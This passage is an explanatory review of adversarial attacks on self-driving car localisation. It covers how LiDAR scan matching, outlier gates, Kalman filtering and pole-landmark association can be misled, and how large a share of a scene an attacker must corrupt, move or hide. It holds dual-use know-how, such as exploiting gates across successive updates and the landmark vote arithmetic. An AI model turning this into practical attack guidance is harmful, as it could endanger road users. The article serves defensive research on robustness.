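# Adversarial attacks on self-driving car localisation, and how much of the surroundings they must change

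## How does a self-driving car work out where it is?

Localisation is the task of estimating a vehicle's position and orientation, together called its pose, usually relative to a map stored on board. Many self-driving cars do this by comparing sensor data with the map. Some match landmarks, which are distinct mapped objects such as poles, signs and lane markings. Others match whole scans from a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. An adversarial attack on localisation is a deliberate attempt to make the pose estimate wrong, for instance by placing objects beside the road, aiming a laser at the sensor, transmitting false satellite signals or corrupting the map.

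In 2020, there was still little research on attacks against localisation. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) observed that security research on automated driving had concentrated on perception, for example on stickers that make a camera misread a traffic sign. Localisation was also considered hard to disrupt. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) notes that localisation systems tolerate partial blockage of the view, so random changes to a scan achieve little, but it also reports errors of several metres caused by aiming a laser from a carefully chosen spot. How much of the surroundings an attacker must change is therefore an open question, and the answer depends on how the car estimates its position.

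A self-driving car cannot rely on satellite positioning alone. Reid, Houts and colleagues (2019), in *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*, put the accuracy of GPS under open skies at 1 to 5 m, while a car in its lane has well under a metre to spare on either side. Receivers that use corrections from ground stations can reach centimetre accuracy, but reflections and atmospheric delays degrade the signal.

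### One position update, step by step

*Robust Localization for Autonomous Vehicles in Highway Scenes* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for driverless lorries that has been road-tested for more than a million kilometres. In each update, the software first predicts the lorry's pose by adding its latest motion to the previous pose. It does this a hundred times a second, using acceleration and rate of turn measured by an inertial measurement unit, a package of accelerometers and gyroscopes. Any error carries over into the next step, so the software also keeps a running estimate of the pose's uncertainty.

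The lorry's LiDARs scan the surroundings ten times a second, and each scan produces a set of 3D points called a point cloud. Each point has an intensity, the strength of the returning pulse, which helps to distinguish painted markings from bare road. The software compares the cloud with two maps. The first divides space into cubes 0.8 m wide and stores the average position and spread of the laser points in each. The second stores intensity in squares 12.5 cm wide.

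A quick alignment fixes height, pitch and roll, for which the ground is a good reference. The software then lays out 8,000 candidate poses around the prediction, within half a metre sideways, a metre lengthways and half a degree of heading, and scores each against both maps. It takes the weighted average of the candidates as the LiDAR's measurement of the pose, and their scatter as the uncertainty of that measurement. The whole localisation method takes 46 milliseconds on average. Because the candidates cover such a small range, one match cannot place the car more than about half a metre to the side of the prediction, however badly the scan fits the map, so a larger error has to build up over several updates.

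Many systems check a measurement before using it. An outlier gate is a limit beyond which the software discards a measurement that disagrees with the expected pose. Write x for the predicted position, z for the measured one, and P and V for their variances (the squares of their uncertainties). In one dimension, the common test rejects the measurement when

(z − x)² / (P + V) > 3.841,

which means a disagreement of more than about 1.96 times the combined uncertainty. Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu and the main target of Shen and colleagues, applies a test of this type.

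A measurement that passes goes on to sensor fusion, the combination of several sensors into one estimate. The usual tool is a Kalman filter, which Shen and colleagues found in 14 of 18 recent conference papers on fused localisation. It moves the estimate part of the way from prediction to measurement:

new estimate = x + K(z − x), where K = P / (P + V).

Suppose the prediction is uncertain by 10 cm and the LiDAR match by 5 cm. Then K is 0.8, so the estimate moves four-fifths of the way to the measurement, and the gate rejects any measurement more than about 22 cm from the prediction. If the prediction's uncertainty grows to 30 cm, the gate widens to about 60 cm and K rises to 0.97. When the prediction is less certain, the filter accepts larger disagreements and follows the measurement more closely, which matters a good deal to an attacker.

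Satellite data go into the same calculation. Apollo takes in a satellite position once a second, a LiDAR match five times a second and inertial data 200 times a second. Cheng and colleagues use satellite data only to start the system, because they found that reception and correction services failed sporadically.

All of this weighting depends on accurate uncertainty estimates, which are hard to get for map matching. Dolatabadi, Ayar and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Error Covariance Estimation for Precise LiDAR Localization*, trace matching errors to "degeneracy", where the shape of a scene does not determine the pose in every direction. They trained a neural network to predict the uncertainty of each match, which improved accuracy by 2 cm. That is a large gain for the field, since Cheng and colleagues measured typical sideways errors on urban roads of 1.9 cm for their own system, 3.4 cm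 for Apollo and 1.6 cm for Autoware, an open-source driving system.

### Sparse landmarks and dense point clouds

A landmark system needs far less data than the lorry system, which matches dense scans. *Pole-based Vehicle Localization with Vector Maps* (Noizet, Xu and Bonnifait, 2024) describes one that was tested on a 600 m stretch of road in Compiègne, France. Its map stores every street light, traffic light and signpost as a single point on the ground. To find the same poles in a LiDAR scan, the software removes the ground, groups the remaining points into clusters and keeps those that are tall, thin, straight and upright. It uses the predicted pose to place these detections on the map, then pairs them one-to-one with mapped poles so that the total distance over all pairs is as small as possible. A Kalman filter combines the result with satellite positions, wheel speeds and gyroscope readings.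 Cameras can replace the LiDAR, though a single camera gives only a pole's direction, not its distance.

Pairing the poles the car detects with those on the map is the delicate step, because the map contains nothing to distinguish one pole from another. Noizet and colleagues warn that wrong pairs can lead to poor localisation.

Dense methods use scan matching, which means finding the pose that best aligns a new point cloud with a map or an earlier scan. They align the cloud as a whole instead of searching it for particular objects. As Yang, Pham and Yang (2024) explain in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of LiDAR Odometry and Localization*, these methods all search for the rotation R and translation t that bring the new cloud closest to the reference. They differ in how they measure closeness.

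Iterative Closest Point (ICP) measures it point by point. For each point pᵢ of the new scan the algorithm picks the nearest reference point qᵢ, and it then minimises the sum of squared distances

E(R, t) = Σᵢ ‖R pᵢ + t − qᵢ‖².

After that move, some points have new nearest neighbours, so the algorithm pairs the points again and repeats the process until the pose barely changes. The starting guess must be close to the true pose, because a poor guess produces wrong pairs that later rounds may not correct. *BEVMAPMATCH* (2026) describes ICP against a stored map as common practice. Matching to such maps can be very accurate, but dense maps are expensive to produce, maintain and extend.

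The Normal Distributions Transform (NDT) matches new points to cells of the reference cloud instead of to individual points. It summarises the points in each cell by a mean μ and a covariance matrix C, which records how far they spread in each direction. A new point at position u in a cell adds a penalty of (u − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (u − μ), and the algorithm seeks the pose with the lowest total penalty. If a cell contains a piece of flat wall, its points barely spread at right angles to the wall, so an error of 10 cm in that direction adds a large penalty, while the same error along the wall adds little. Autoware uses a variant of NDT, and the 0.8 m cubes of the lorry system are an NDT map.

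Learned registration uses a neural network for part of the work. DeLORA, one of the programs that Yang and colleagues tested, flattens each scan into an image and predicts the vehicle's motion directly from it. LocNDF replaces the stored points with a network, trained in advance, that gives the distance from any location to the nearest mapped surface. It still searches for the best pose, which is the one that makes those distances smallest. Cheng and colleagues judge that geometric methods are still the most widely used in real systems.

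### Errors that accumulate and errors that the map corrects

What the software compares each scan with matters as much as the algorithm it uses. In odometry, it aligns each scan with the scans just before it and adds up the movements. At ten scans a second, a bias of one millimetre per scan, always in the same direction, adds up to 60 cm after a minute. In SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), the vehicle builds the map it locates itself in, so errors accumulate in the same way until it returns to a place it has already mapped and can correct them (loop closure).

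Each match to a prior map gives a new position estimate, so a good match removes the error left by earlier estimates. The search can find the right alignment only while the predicted position stays close enough to the true one, which in the lorry system means within roughly half a metre sideways.

Yang and colleagues compared the two arrangements under 18 kinds of artificial fault, including fog, snow, stray points and missing beams. Stray points raised the position error of KISS-ICP, an odometry program, from under 0.6% to over 80%. LocNDF, which uses a prior map, lost no accuracy under any fault. The result fits the theory, but it is limited evidence that maps help, because LocNDF was the only map-based program tested, it ran on a different set of recordings, and no attacker chose the faults to cause the largest error.

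Researchers score these systems in two ways. Absolute pose error is the difference between the estimated and the true pose at one moment. Relative pose error is the difference between the estimated and the true motion from one moment to another. If an estimate jumps 3 m from the true position and stays 3 m off, the relative error spikes once, while the absolute error remains at 3 m. Slow drift adds little to the relative error between neighbouring scans, but it can carry a car out of its lane. Absolute error, especially its sideways component, therefore matters more for road safety.

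### How a wrong pose becomes a wrong path

A self-driving car uses localisation to work out where it is and perception to detect what surrounds it. In the designs that Shen and colleagues examined, perception only detects obstacles, and localisation alone determines whether the car has strayed from the road. A car with faultless perception can therefore still drive over a kerb if its localisation is wrong. In *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023) propose lane detection by camera as a safeguard. It could reveal such an error, but it gives the car's position only within the current lane, not on the map.

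The planner sets a path along the centre of the mapped lane, and the controller steers to keep the car's estimated position on that path, adjusting the steering 100 times a second in Apollo's case. If the estimate is 50 cm to the right of the car's true position, the controller steers left until the estimate is back on the centre line, which leaves the car 50 cm to the left of it. Any sideways error in the estimate therefore shifts the car by the same distance in the opposite direction, while the car's own records show it centred.

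Attack studies often count an attack as successful if the sideways error exceeds 0.29 m on local roads or 0.74 m on motorways. Nagata and colleagues take these limits from *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020), a study of camera-based lane keeping rather than localisation. Each limit is the distance a car in the middle of its lane can move sideways before it touches the line, (L − C)/2, where L is the width of the lane and C the width of the car. Sato and colleagues obtained 0.285 m and 0.735 m for a Toyota RAV4 with its mirrors and standard American lanes. If the motorway lane is 3.6 m wide, the car must be 2.13 m wide and the local lane only 2.7 m. Reid and colleagues, then at Ford, describe a 2.7 m lane as an exception, typical of quiet residential streets.

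| Sideways limit | Local road | Motorway | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car touches the lane line (Toyota RAV4) | 0.285 m | 0.735 m | Sato and colleagues |
| Car touches the lane line (Lincoln MKZ) | 0.295 m | 0.745 m | Shen and colleagues, 2020 |
| Car goes beyond the road shoulder | 0.895 m | 1.945 m | Shen and colleagues, 2020 |
| Car is wholly in the next lane | 2.405 m | 2.855 m | Shen and colleagues, 2020 |
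| Error bound for safe operation | 0.29 m | 0.57 m | Reid and colleagues |

*Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) also arrives at 0.29 m for lane keeping on local roads, but its agreement with Reid and colleagues is partly a coincidence. Reid and colleagues assumed wider lanes of 3.0 to 3.3 m but added tight bends, larger vehicles and an allowance for heading error, and they wanted the bound to fail no more than once in a hundred million hours. The 2022 paper's figure also has to cover errors in the map.

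*Operational requirements for localization in autonomous vehicles* (2023) disputes limits based on lane geometry, calling them far too restrictive for real driving because an error towards the outer edge of the outermost lane may do no harm. Cheng and colleagues are stricter, allowing their wide lorries an error of just 20 cm. If an attack causes a 4 m error, it exceeds every limit in the table, but a 30 cm error counts as a success only on a narrow street, and only in the sense that the vehicle touches a line.

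### Physical change and sensed change

The amount of change that causes such an error can be measured in the street or in the sensor's data. A physical change alters objects in the street, such as when someone moves a sign or puts up a board. A sensed change alters the data the sensor reports, whether or not the street itself has changed. The two can differ greatly in size. Spoofing means sending false signals that a sensor processes as genuine, and the laser spoofing that Nagata and colleagues build on can erase almost all points across an 80° sector of a scan without moving any object in the street.

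Large changes in what the LiDAR senses also occur in ordinary driving. Roadside mowing can lower the measured terrain by a metre, and on some stretches of motorway the grass makes up most of the scan. Two large lorries, one on each side of the car, add only two objects to the road but hide much of what the LiDAR would otherwise detect. Cheng and colleagues tested three systems on seven recordings with heavy blockage of this general kind, and counted a failure when the error exceeded 20 cm sideways, 50 cm lengthways or 0.3° of heading. Apollo failed on five of the seven, Autoware on one and their own system on none, so the effect of a large sensed change depends heavily on the matching method.

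## Why does a small change usually fail to shift the position estimate?

A LiDAR scan contains thousands of measurements, but the localisation system uses them to estimate only six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation. When a few measurements are false, the many correct ones dilute their effect on the estimate.

Suppose a car averages ten equally reliable measurements of its sideways position. If an attacker shifts three of them by 1 m in the same direction, the average moves by 3 × 1 m / 10 = 0.30 m, just enough for a car in the middle of a narrow lane to touch the line. The error equals the share of measurements corrupted multiplied by the size of the shift, so a large shift can make up for a small share. For example, shifting one measurement by 3 m also moves the average by 0.30 m.

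Scan matching usually has an outlier gate that checks each point, in addition to the gate described earlier, which compares the finished pose with the prediction. The per-point gate prevents an attacker from shifting the estimate with a single large error. If the software discards every measurement more than 0.5 m from its expected value, it drops the one that is wrong by 3 m, and the other nine give the right answer. A false measurement that stays inside the gate moves the average by at most 0.5 m / 10 = 0.05 m, so the attacker needs six of the ten to cause the same 0.30 m error. In general, the share of measurements an attacker must falsify is the intended error divided by the largest deviation the gate allows. With a gate of 0.2 m, falsifying all ten could not produce a 0.30 m error in one update.

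Deleting measurements has a weaker effect than shifting them, because the remaining ones are still centred on the true position. If each measurement has a random error of 10 cm, deleting three of ten raises the uncertainty of their average from 3.2 cm to 3.8 cm but adds no bias. This holds only while the remaining measurements are enough to determine the position, and in a real street that depends on which points were deleted.

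### From ten measurements to a whole scan

The points in a real scan do not all affect the position estimate equally. In *Toward Certifying Maps for Safe Registration-based Localization Under Adverse Conditions*, Laconte, Lisus and Barfoot (2023) worked out the corresponding sum for ICP. They were concerned with snow, parked cars and outdated maps rather than attackers, but they calculated the most harmful corruption possible, which is also what a perfectly informed attacker would choose.

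Their version of ICP measures how far each scan point lies from the nearest mapped surface, along the surface's normal (the direction at right angles to it). The model is

y = Ax + w + Qf.

The vector y lists these distances, and x is the correction to the pose, made up of a translation and a small rotation. Each row of A describes which way the surface at one point faces and how strongly a rotation of the car would change the distance measured there. The term w is ordinary random noise. The faults f can be large and need not average out, and the matrix Q uses zeros and ones to assign them to particular measurements.

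Least squares, the method of minimising the sum of squared disagreements, gives the estimate

x̂ = Hy, with H = (AᵀΣ⁻¹A)⁻¹AᵀΣ⁻¹,

where Σ is the covariance of the noise. The error in the pose is then H(w + Qf). Each entry of H is an influence: it gives the distance that one component of the pose moves for every metre of error in one measurement. In the example of the ten measurements, A is a column of ones and every influence is 1/10.

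The gate keeps a measurement only if it lies within a distance d of its expected value. To do the most damage, an attacker would push every corrupted measurement to the edge of the gate, in whichever direction moves the pose the intended way. The largest possible error in one component of the pose is therefore

|noise from the untouched points| + d × (sum of the absolute influences of the corrupted points).

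The paper's derivation defines this sum as the sum of absolute values, but the paper writes it with an infinity-norm sign, which a reader could take to mean the largest single influence.

Because the noise is random, Laconte and colleagues call a pose unsafe when the chance of exceeding the error limit is above 1%. Noise matters when there are few measurements. With ten measurements, each with 10 cm of noise, a gate of 30 cm and a limit of 20 cm, the average stays safe with up to four false measurements, compared with six without noise. Over thousands of laser points, the noise almost averages out, and the result depends mainly on the sum of influences.

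### How much corruption real maps tolerate

Laconte and colleagues define resilience as the largest share of a scan that can be corrupted before the pose becomes unsafe. They calculated it along three routes: an urban drive from the Boreas dataset, a winter trail in a Quebec forest, and the tunnels used for an underground robotics contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. At each position they simulated a scan from the map, with a gate of 30 cm and noise of 10 cm. Testing every combination of points would take too long, so they divided the view into 30 sectors and corrupted whole sectors instead. Parked cars and other obstacles also tend to affect all the points in a sector together.

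| Mean resilience (lowest to highest) | 20 cm limit lengthways and sideways | 50 cm lengthways, 20 cm sideways | 20 cm both ways, plus 0.05 rad of heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 14.9% (6.7–23.3) | 17.3% (6.7–26.7) | 13.1% (0.0–23.3) |
| Forest | 12.1% (6.7–23.3) | 12.6% (6.7–23.3) | 12.0% (6.7–23.3) |
| Tunnels | 8.4% (3.3–16.7) | 10.4% (3.3–20.0) | 6.0% (0.0–13.3) |

If the sectors cover the full circle, each spans 12°, and the urban mean is about 54° of the view. The weakest urban positions tolerate only two corrupted sectors. One of them is a large crossroads with almost no structure nearby, where corrupting about 6.5% of the scan is enough to push the error past the 20 cm limit. Resilience is around 12% on the main street and around 20% on smaller streets lined with houses.

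Resilience also depends on the error limit. On the main street, few nearby structures help fix the car's position along the road, so the lengthways error reaches the 20 cm limit before the sideways error does. A lengthways error is usually less dangerous for a car keeping to its lane, and allowing 50 cm lengthways raises mean urban resilience to 17.3%. When Laconte and colleagues also required the heading to be right within 0.05 radians (about 3°), the lowest urban resilience fell to zero, meaning a single corrupted sector could make the pose unsafe on some stretches of the main street.

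### Why these shares are so far below two thirds

With a gate of 30 cm and a limit of 20 cm, an attacker would have to corrupt two thirds of the scan if every point constrained the position equally. The urban mean is less than a quarter of that, largely because most points do little to constrain the position in any one direction. A wall beside the road fixes the car's sideways position but hardly constrains its position along the road, and the ground fixes only height and tilt. If 30 points in a scan of 100 lie on surfaces that face sideways, only those 30 determine the sideways position. Each has an influence of 1/30, so 20 false points, or 20% of the scan, produce a 20 cm error. If just ten points face sideways, as might happen at an open crossroads, seven false points are enough.

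Localisability is roboticists' term for how well a scene determines a robot's pose. Tuna, Nubert and colleagues (2022) measure it in *X-ICP* by scoring each point for each direction of movement. A point scores 1 if its surface is perpendicular to the direction and 0 if it is parallel. In most of their experiments, they ignored scores below 0.17, which noise could easily produce. They added up the remaining scores to classify each direction as localisable, partially localisable or not localisable. Their software leaves the initial guess unchanged in any direction that is not localisable.

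Ordinary ICP has no such safeguard. *Degenerate in Whose Frame?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a tunnel it still returns a complete pose, filling in the missing component from the initial guess or from noise. The paper also shows that a simple list of weak directions can mislead. In a perfectly round tunnel, moving the origin of the vehicle's coordinates by one metre changes which movements the software flags as weak, although the tunnel and the scan are the same. In tests on 365 pairs of real scans, the flags rarely changed, but the correction applied by one common remedy changed in 44.5 to 69.5% of pairs, depending on the dataset. The typical change was a few millimetres or less, and the largest was 0.87 m.

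A scan with good localisability when clean may still be vulnerable to corrupted points. For example, a single long wall can fix the car's sideways position very precisely, but if something corrupts the points on that wall, the scan has no other points that would reveal the error.

Rotation further lowers the share of false points that ICP can tolerate. ICP has to estimate the car's heading together with its position, and an error in one can cause an error in the other. For example, a wall might begin 10 m ahead of the car, with five laser points at 10 m and five at 20 m. To find its sideways distance from the line of the wall, the car must extend that line back to its own position. The result is twice the average sideways distance of the near points minus the average for the far points, so each near point has a weight of 0.4 and each far point a weight of −0.2. Two false near points, each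 off by 30 cm sideways, cause an error of 24 cm. If all ten points had equal weight, eight would have to be off by 30 cm to cause the same error.

The direction of each shift also matters. In the same example, moving all ten points 30 cm to the left moves the estimate by 30 cm, but moving the near points left and the far points right by the same amount moves it by 90 cm. Laconte and colleagues found a similar pattern in the tunnel maps. Shifting a whole stretch of wall one way mostly made ICP rotate the estimated pose. The most damaging corruption moved different parts of the wall in different directions, so the rotations cancelled and the full error was sideways.

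Resilience is a worst-case measure because the corrupted sectors are the most damaging ones at that position and the pose counts as unsafe as soon as any component exceeds its limit. Corrupting an equally large random part of the view would usually do much less harm.

### What real objects can do to a scan

To reach the calculated error, an attacker would have to move each chosen point along the normal of its mapped surface, as far as the gate allows, and choose the direction separately for each point. A solid object cannot do this because it blocks the laser in front of a wall, which can only bring points closer to the car. If the object stands a metre in front of the wall, a 30 cm gate discards its points, and the result is similar to deleting the wall points behind it. Similar objects on both sides of the road shift the estimate in opposite directions, so their effects largely cancel out.

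Ordinary objects sometimes meet part of the requirement by accident. On the forest route, the robot leaves a garage with one wall of the building beside it and snowbanks elsewhere, and the calculated resilience drops to 10%. During the original recording, a truck was parked next to that wall. Its side was close enough to the mapped surface for ICP to accept the points, so all the measurements there were off by a small amount, which is the kind of fault the calculation assumes. Snow piled against a building can have the same effect.

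Lasers can alter more of a scan than solid objects can. Spoofing can erase an 80° sector, which is 22% of a full circle and more than the mean urban resilience, although erasing points does much less harm than shifting them in the best way for the attacker. Nagata and colleagues choose their attack sites with a vulnerability score based on how much each point influences the match.

### Damage that nobody designed

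Tests with weather, obstacles and sensor faults show how much corruption scan matching can tolerate when the corruption isn't designed to cause harm. In *Analysis of Occlusion Effects for Map-Based Self-Localization in Urban Areas*, Endo, Javanmardi and Kamijo (2021) added artificial obstacles to data from real streets, because buses and other large vehicles can cause sudden errors that an average over a whole drive conceals. Zhang, Laconte and colleagues (2024), summarising that study in *Prepared for the Worst*, report that the average error grew as more of the scene was hidden, and that large errors could arise once at least half of it was hidden. Half the scene is over three times the mean urban resilience of 14.9%. The two figures come from different places and software, but the difference is in the direction that the calculation predicts.

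Snow disrupts localisation less than one might expect. In *Are We Ready for Radar to Replace Lidar in All-Weather Mapping*, Burnett, Wu and colleagues (2022) compared LiDAR with radar on the Boreas data and, contrary to their expectations, obtained the best accuracy from LiDAR even during a snowstorm. In *On the Importance of Quantifying Visibility for Autonomous Vehicles under Extreme Precipitation*, Courcelle, Baril and colleagues (2022) also found ICP surprisingly robust to snowfall, although sudden gusts of snow could greatly reduce its accuracy. Steady snowfall scatters false points through the whole scan, many of them far from any mapped surface. A gust can produce a dense cluster in one place, which ICP has difficulty distinguishing from a nearby landmark.

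In *A Sensor-Aware Phenomenological Framework for Lidar Degradation Simulation and SLAM Robustness Evaluation*, Felix, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested five odometry and SLAM programs with three LiDARs. At four levels of severity, from light to extreme, they deleted roughly 15 to 40% of the points, added 1 to 5 cm of noise, narrowed the view by about 10 to 40° and removed local patches. With a spinning LiDAR on an outdoor road, the programs' mean errors were 0.45 to 0.84 m under light damage and 0.42 to 1.38 m under extreme damage. One program was more accurate under extreme damage than light, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

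The same programs failed badly with one of the solid-state sensors, the Livox Avia. In two indoor offices their mean errors were between 0.09 and 0.44 m under light damage, but most exceeded a metre under extreme damage and the worst reached 7 m. Felix and colleagues attribute the largest errors to a collapse in point density, after which the software failed to find its position again. One program also reached an error of over 5 m on the outdoor road with this sensor. The results show that tolerance of damage can end abruptly, but they are weak evidence about cars that match scans to a stored map, because these programs build their own maps.

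The location of the damage can matter more than the amount. When Yang and colleagues thinned out points in local patches, the error of the odometry program MULLS rose from 0.3% to over 18%. MULLS relies on distinctive features such as edges and flat surfaces, and the thinning destroyed clusters of points that it uses to detect them. Yang and colleagues chose the patches at random, so an attacker who knew which clusters mattered could presumably cause the same error with fewer patches.

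### How far to trust the calculation

The formula for the worst error treats ICP as a single step, with each scan point already matched to the correct mapped surface. To test this simplification, Laconte and colleagues corrupted 25% of a simulated scan in each of 250 sections of the Boreas map, then ran ordinary iterative ICP with the same gate. The formula predicted a larger error than ICP produced in the great majority of cases. Where it underestimated the error, the difference was on the order of centimetres or milliradians. With wide gates it sometimes overestimated the error by as much as 80 cm, probably because ICP matched some corrupted points to the wrong surfaces and these mismatches happened to reduce the error.

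The formula therefore approximates an upper limit well, but it has not been proven to be one. It works best where the surroundings have clear flat surfaces, because pairing a point with the wrong part of the same wall still gives the same distance. Bushes and other irregular objects caused most of the large discrepancies. The check also started ICP from the true pose and took its scans from the map itself, so it did not include changes to a street after it was mapped. Yang and colleagues also object that current systems use more advanced variants of ICP or other methods, to which the figures may not apply.

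*Prepared for the Worst* avoids some of these simplifications by attacking iterative ICP directly. Zhang, Laconte and colleagues trained a neural network to maximise the pose error by moving the points of a scan, with a penalty for moving any point further than a set distance. They trained it on 20,000 scans from two drives in the Boreas dataset and tested it on four others, about 32 km in all. The ICP version they attacked gave less weight to points that disagreed strongly with the map.

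When the network could move points by about 1 m, the mean position error was 1.86 m, compared with 0.07 m for the original scans. Sliding the whole scan sideways or lengthways gave an error of 1.16 m. This exceeds 1 m because Zhang, Laconte and colleagues allowed the plain shift some extra distance, to compensate for points that the network had moved too far. The network caused about 1.6 times the error of the plain shift, which confirms that moving points differently can cause more error than moving them all together. The error stayed below 2.2 m at most locations but reached 3 to 5 m at a few. Four of the most vulnerable locations were near car parks, where ICP had little to match, while a road with trees on both sides resisted the attack well.

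These errors are large, but the network could alter every point in the scan, so the experiment does not show how few altered points would be enough. The changes also did not have to be ones that an object or a laser could cause, and the network attacked one scan at a time, without the motion data that a car would use to check the result.

To compare the network with the earlier formula, Zhang, Laconte and colleagues extended the formula to the whole scan. The two methods found similar errors in many places. The formula found larger errors in structured surroundings, such as a highway with buildings alongside, while the network found larger errors in irregular surroundings, by a wide margin at some locations. A map certified with the formula alone could therefore contain places that are more vulnerable than they appear.

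The two studies also used very different gates, 30 cm and 5 m, though both describe their settings as typical of practice. The gate greatly affects how much an attacker must change. With equally weighted measurements and a simple 5 m gate, 4% of the measurements could cause an error of 20 cm. The learned-attack study offsets much of the wide gate's effect by using a Cauchy weighting with a scale of 1 m. Under this weighting, a false point pulls hardest when it is about 1 m off, where it has only half its normal weight. By the same arithmetic, the attacker would then need about 28% of the measurements. Resilience figures are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the gate and weighting used.

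### Why the error has to last

A single false match barely moves the car. In the earlier filter example, a match that is off by 20 cm passes the gate and moves the position estimate by 16 cm. If the next match, a tenth of a second later, is correct and has the same weight, it cuts the error to about 3 cm before the steering has taken the car far.

An attack must keep up its effect over many scans while the car moves and the view changes. At 50 km/h, a car takes about two seconds to cover 30 m of road, during which the LiDAR completes about 20 scans. In each scan, the corrupted points must make up a large enough share of the points that determine the car's sideways position, and they must shift the estimate in the same direction. If the car reaches a street with more houses halfway through, the corrupted share may become too small.

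With a stored map, errors from repeating the same false match do not add up, so ten matches that are each 20 cm off leave the estimate 20 cm off. To cause a larger error, the attacker has to exploit the initial guess. The gate is centred on the predicted pose, which carries over the error of the last estimate. Laconte and colleagues assume that the initial guess is close to the truth, but acknowledge that a run of bad ICP results could break this assumption, as each result gives the next a worse starting point.

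This could happen with the ten measurements. If the gate is again 0.5 m and the attacker corrupts four of them, the first update causes an error of only 0.20 m. The next prediction is then 0.20 m off, so the gate accepts false measurements up to 0.70 m from the truth. If the attacker moves the four measurements that far, the error grows to 0.28 m. A third update brings it to 0.31 m, beyond the limit that took six false measurements to reach in a single update. With further updates, the error approaches s × d / (1 − s), where s is the corrupted share and d is the gate, which gives 0.33 m here.

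With six false measurements, the error grows from 0.30 to 0.48 and then 0.59 m. The true measurements then lie more than 0.5 m from the prediction, so the gate discards them as outliers and the false ones alone determine the position. This can happen only if more than half the measurements are false, the same threshold as in a majority vote among landmarks.

The calculation favours the attacker, since it assumes that no other sensor corrects the prediction and that the false measurements move a little further with every scan. A parked lorry or a board cannot produce measurements that move like this, because its points stay in the same place on the map. To drag the estimate along, an attacker needs false data that change from one scan to the next.

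## How many landmarks would an attacker have to move, hide or fake?

A car that locates itself by poles and signs may have only about ten landmarks in view, whereas a laser scan contains thousands of points. If the software relies on the largest group of landmarks that are consistent with one another, an attacker has to shift six of the ten by the same amount. Fewer are enough where only a few landmarks are visible or where identical poles stand at regular intervals.

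These counts are theoretical, though studies of faults and accidents support parts of them. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which an attacker moved, hid or faked physical landmarks to mislead a car of this kind. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, lists satellite spoofing among the attacks on localisation. The closest physical attack, in *DisorientLiDAR* (2025), targets point-cloud matching.

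### Deciding which pole is which

Data association is the pairing of detected landmarks with mapped ones. The simplest method uses the car's predicted pose to place each detected pole on the map, then pairs each one separately with the nearest mapped pole. *Long-Term Urban Vehicle Localization Using Pole Landmarks Extracted from 3-D Lidar Scans* (Schaefer, Büscher and colleagues, 2019) uses this method. If identical posts stand 2 m apart, the method fails once the predicted position is more than 1 m off along the row, because each post then appears closer to its neighbour's place on the map than to its own.

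More careful methods consider all the poles together. Joerger, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Data Association Using Innovation Projections for Landmark-Based Localization*, point out that n landmarks can be paired with n mapped ones in n! ways, which for ten landmarks is 3,628,800, although most of these pairings are implausible. The usual criterion picks the pairing with the smallest value of

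γᵀ Y⁻¹ γ,

where γ, called the innovation, lists the differences between the measured and predicted landmark positions, and Y is its covariance. Joerger and colleagues' own method also uses the direction of γ, because each wrong pairing changes it in a predictable way. On a 130-second drive in a city, this lowered the calculated upper limit on the risk of a dangerous, undetected error by orders of magnitude.

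Better association does not protect against a pole that somebody has moved. If a lamp post now stands 3 m from its mapped position, pairing it with the correct map entry produces a measurement that is 3 m wrong. The software needs another way to decide which measurements to trust.

### Six out of ten

Consensus methods look for the pose that the most landmarks support. Carlone (2022) defines the task in *Estimation Contracts for Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception* as finding the largest set of measurements that agree with a single estimate to within a fixed tolerance. These methods treat measurements outside this set as outliers, which do not affect the result.

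The best-known way to search for such a set is RANSAC (random sample consensus). *ROBIN* (2020) describes the algorithm as repeatedly drawing the smallest set of measurements that determines an estimate, and stopping when it finds an estimate that many other measurements agree with. On a flat map, two correctly paired poles fix a car's position and heading. Suppose an attacker has moved six of ten poles by the same distance in the same direction. One draw in three contains two moved poles, and about one in seven or eight contains two unmoved ones. RANSAC therefore soon finds both the false pose and the true one, and it chooses the false pose because six poles agree with it and only four agree with the true one.

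The same arithmetic covers hidden and fake landmarks. The true pose starts with ten votes and the false pose with none. Moving a pole takes a vote from the true pose and gives one to the false pose, so it narrows the gap by two. Hiding a pole or adding a fake one narrows it by one. With m poles moved, h hidden and f faked, the false pose wins if

2m + h + f > 10.

If the attacker hides h of the 10 poles and adds no fakes, they must therefore move more than (10 − h)/2 of the others. Hiding poles reduces the number they must move, but not the total they must hide or move.

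| Hidden | Moved | Left alone | Total altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 9 |

If the map has only ten poles in view, an attacker cannot make the car accept a false pose by adding fake poles alone. The attacker would need eleven fakes to outnumber the real poles, but the false pose has only ten mapped poles to match them with. Hiding poles alone cannot create a false pose either, because every remaining pole supports the true pose. It can only leave the car with too few landmarks to locate itself.

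*Motion Estimation via Robust Decomposition with Constrained Rank* (2014) states that, without extra information about the data, no method can be expected to tolerate more than half of it being wrong. Yet *Outlier-Robust Estimation* (2020) reports algorithms that coped with 80 to 90% outliers in tests. Carlone's explanation is that random errors rarely agree with one another, so a minority of good measurements can still form the largest consistent set. But an attacker who controls a majority of the measurements can make them all fit a pose of the attacker's choosing. The proofs in *TEASER* (2020), a method for aligning point clouds, also need a stronger assumption about the number of good measurements when an adversary chooses the bad ones.

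Carlone also describes handling a false majority by returning a short list of candidate poses instead of one. If four landmarks support one position and six support another, the software keeps both until other evidence, such as the car's motion, rules one out.

### What the count assumes

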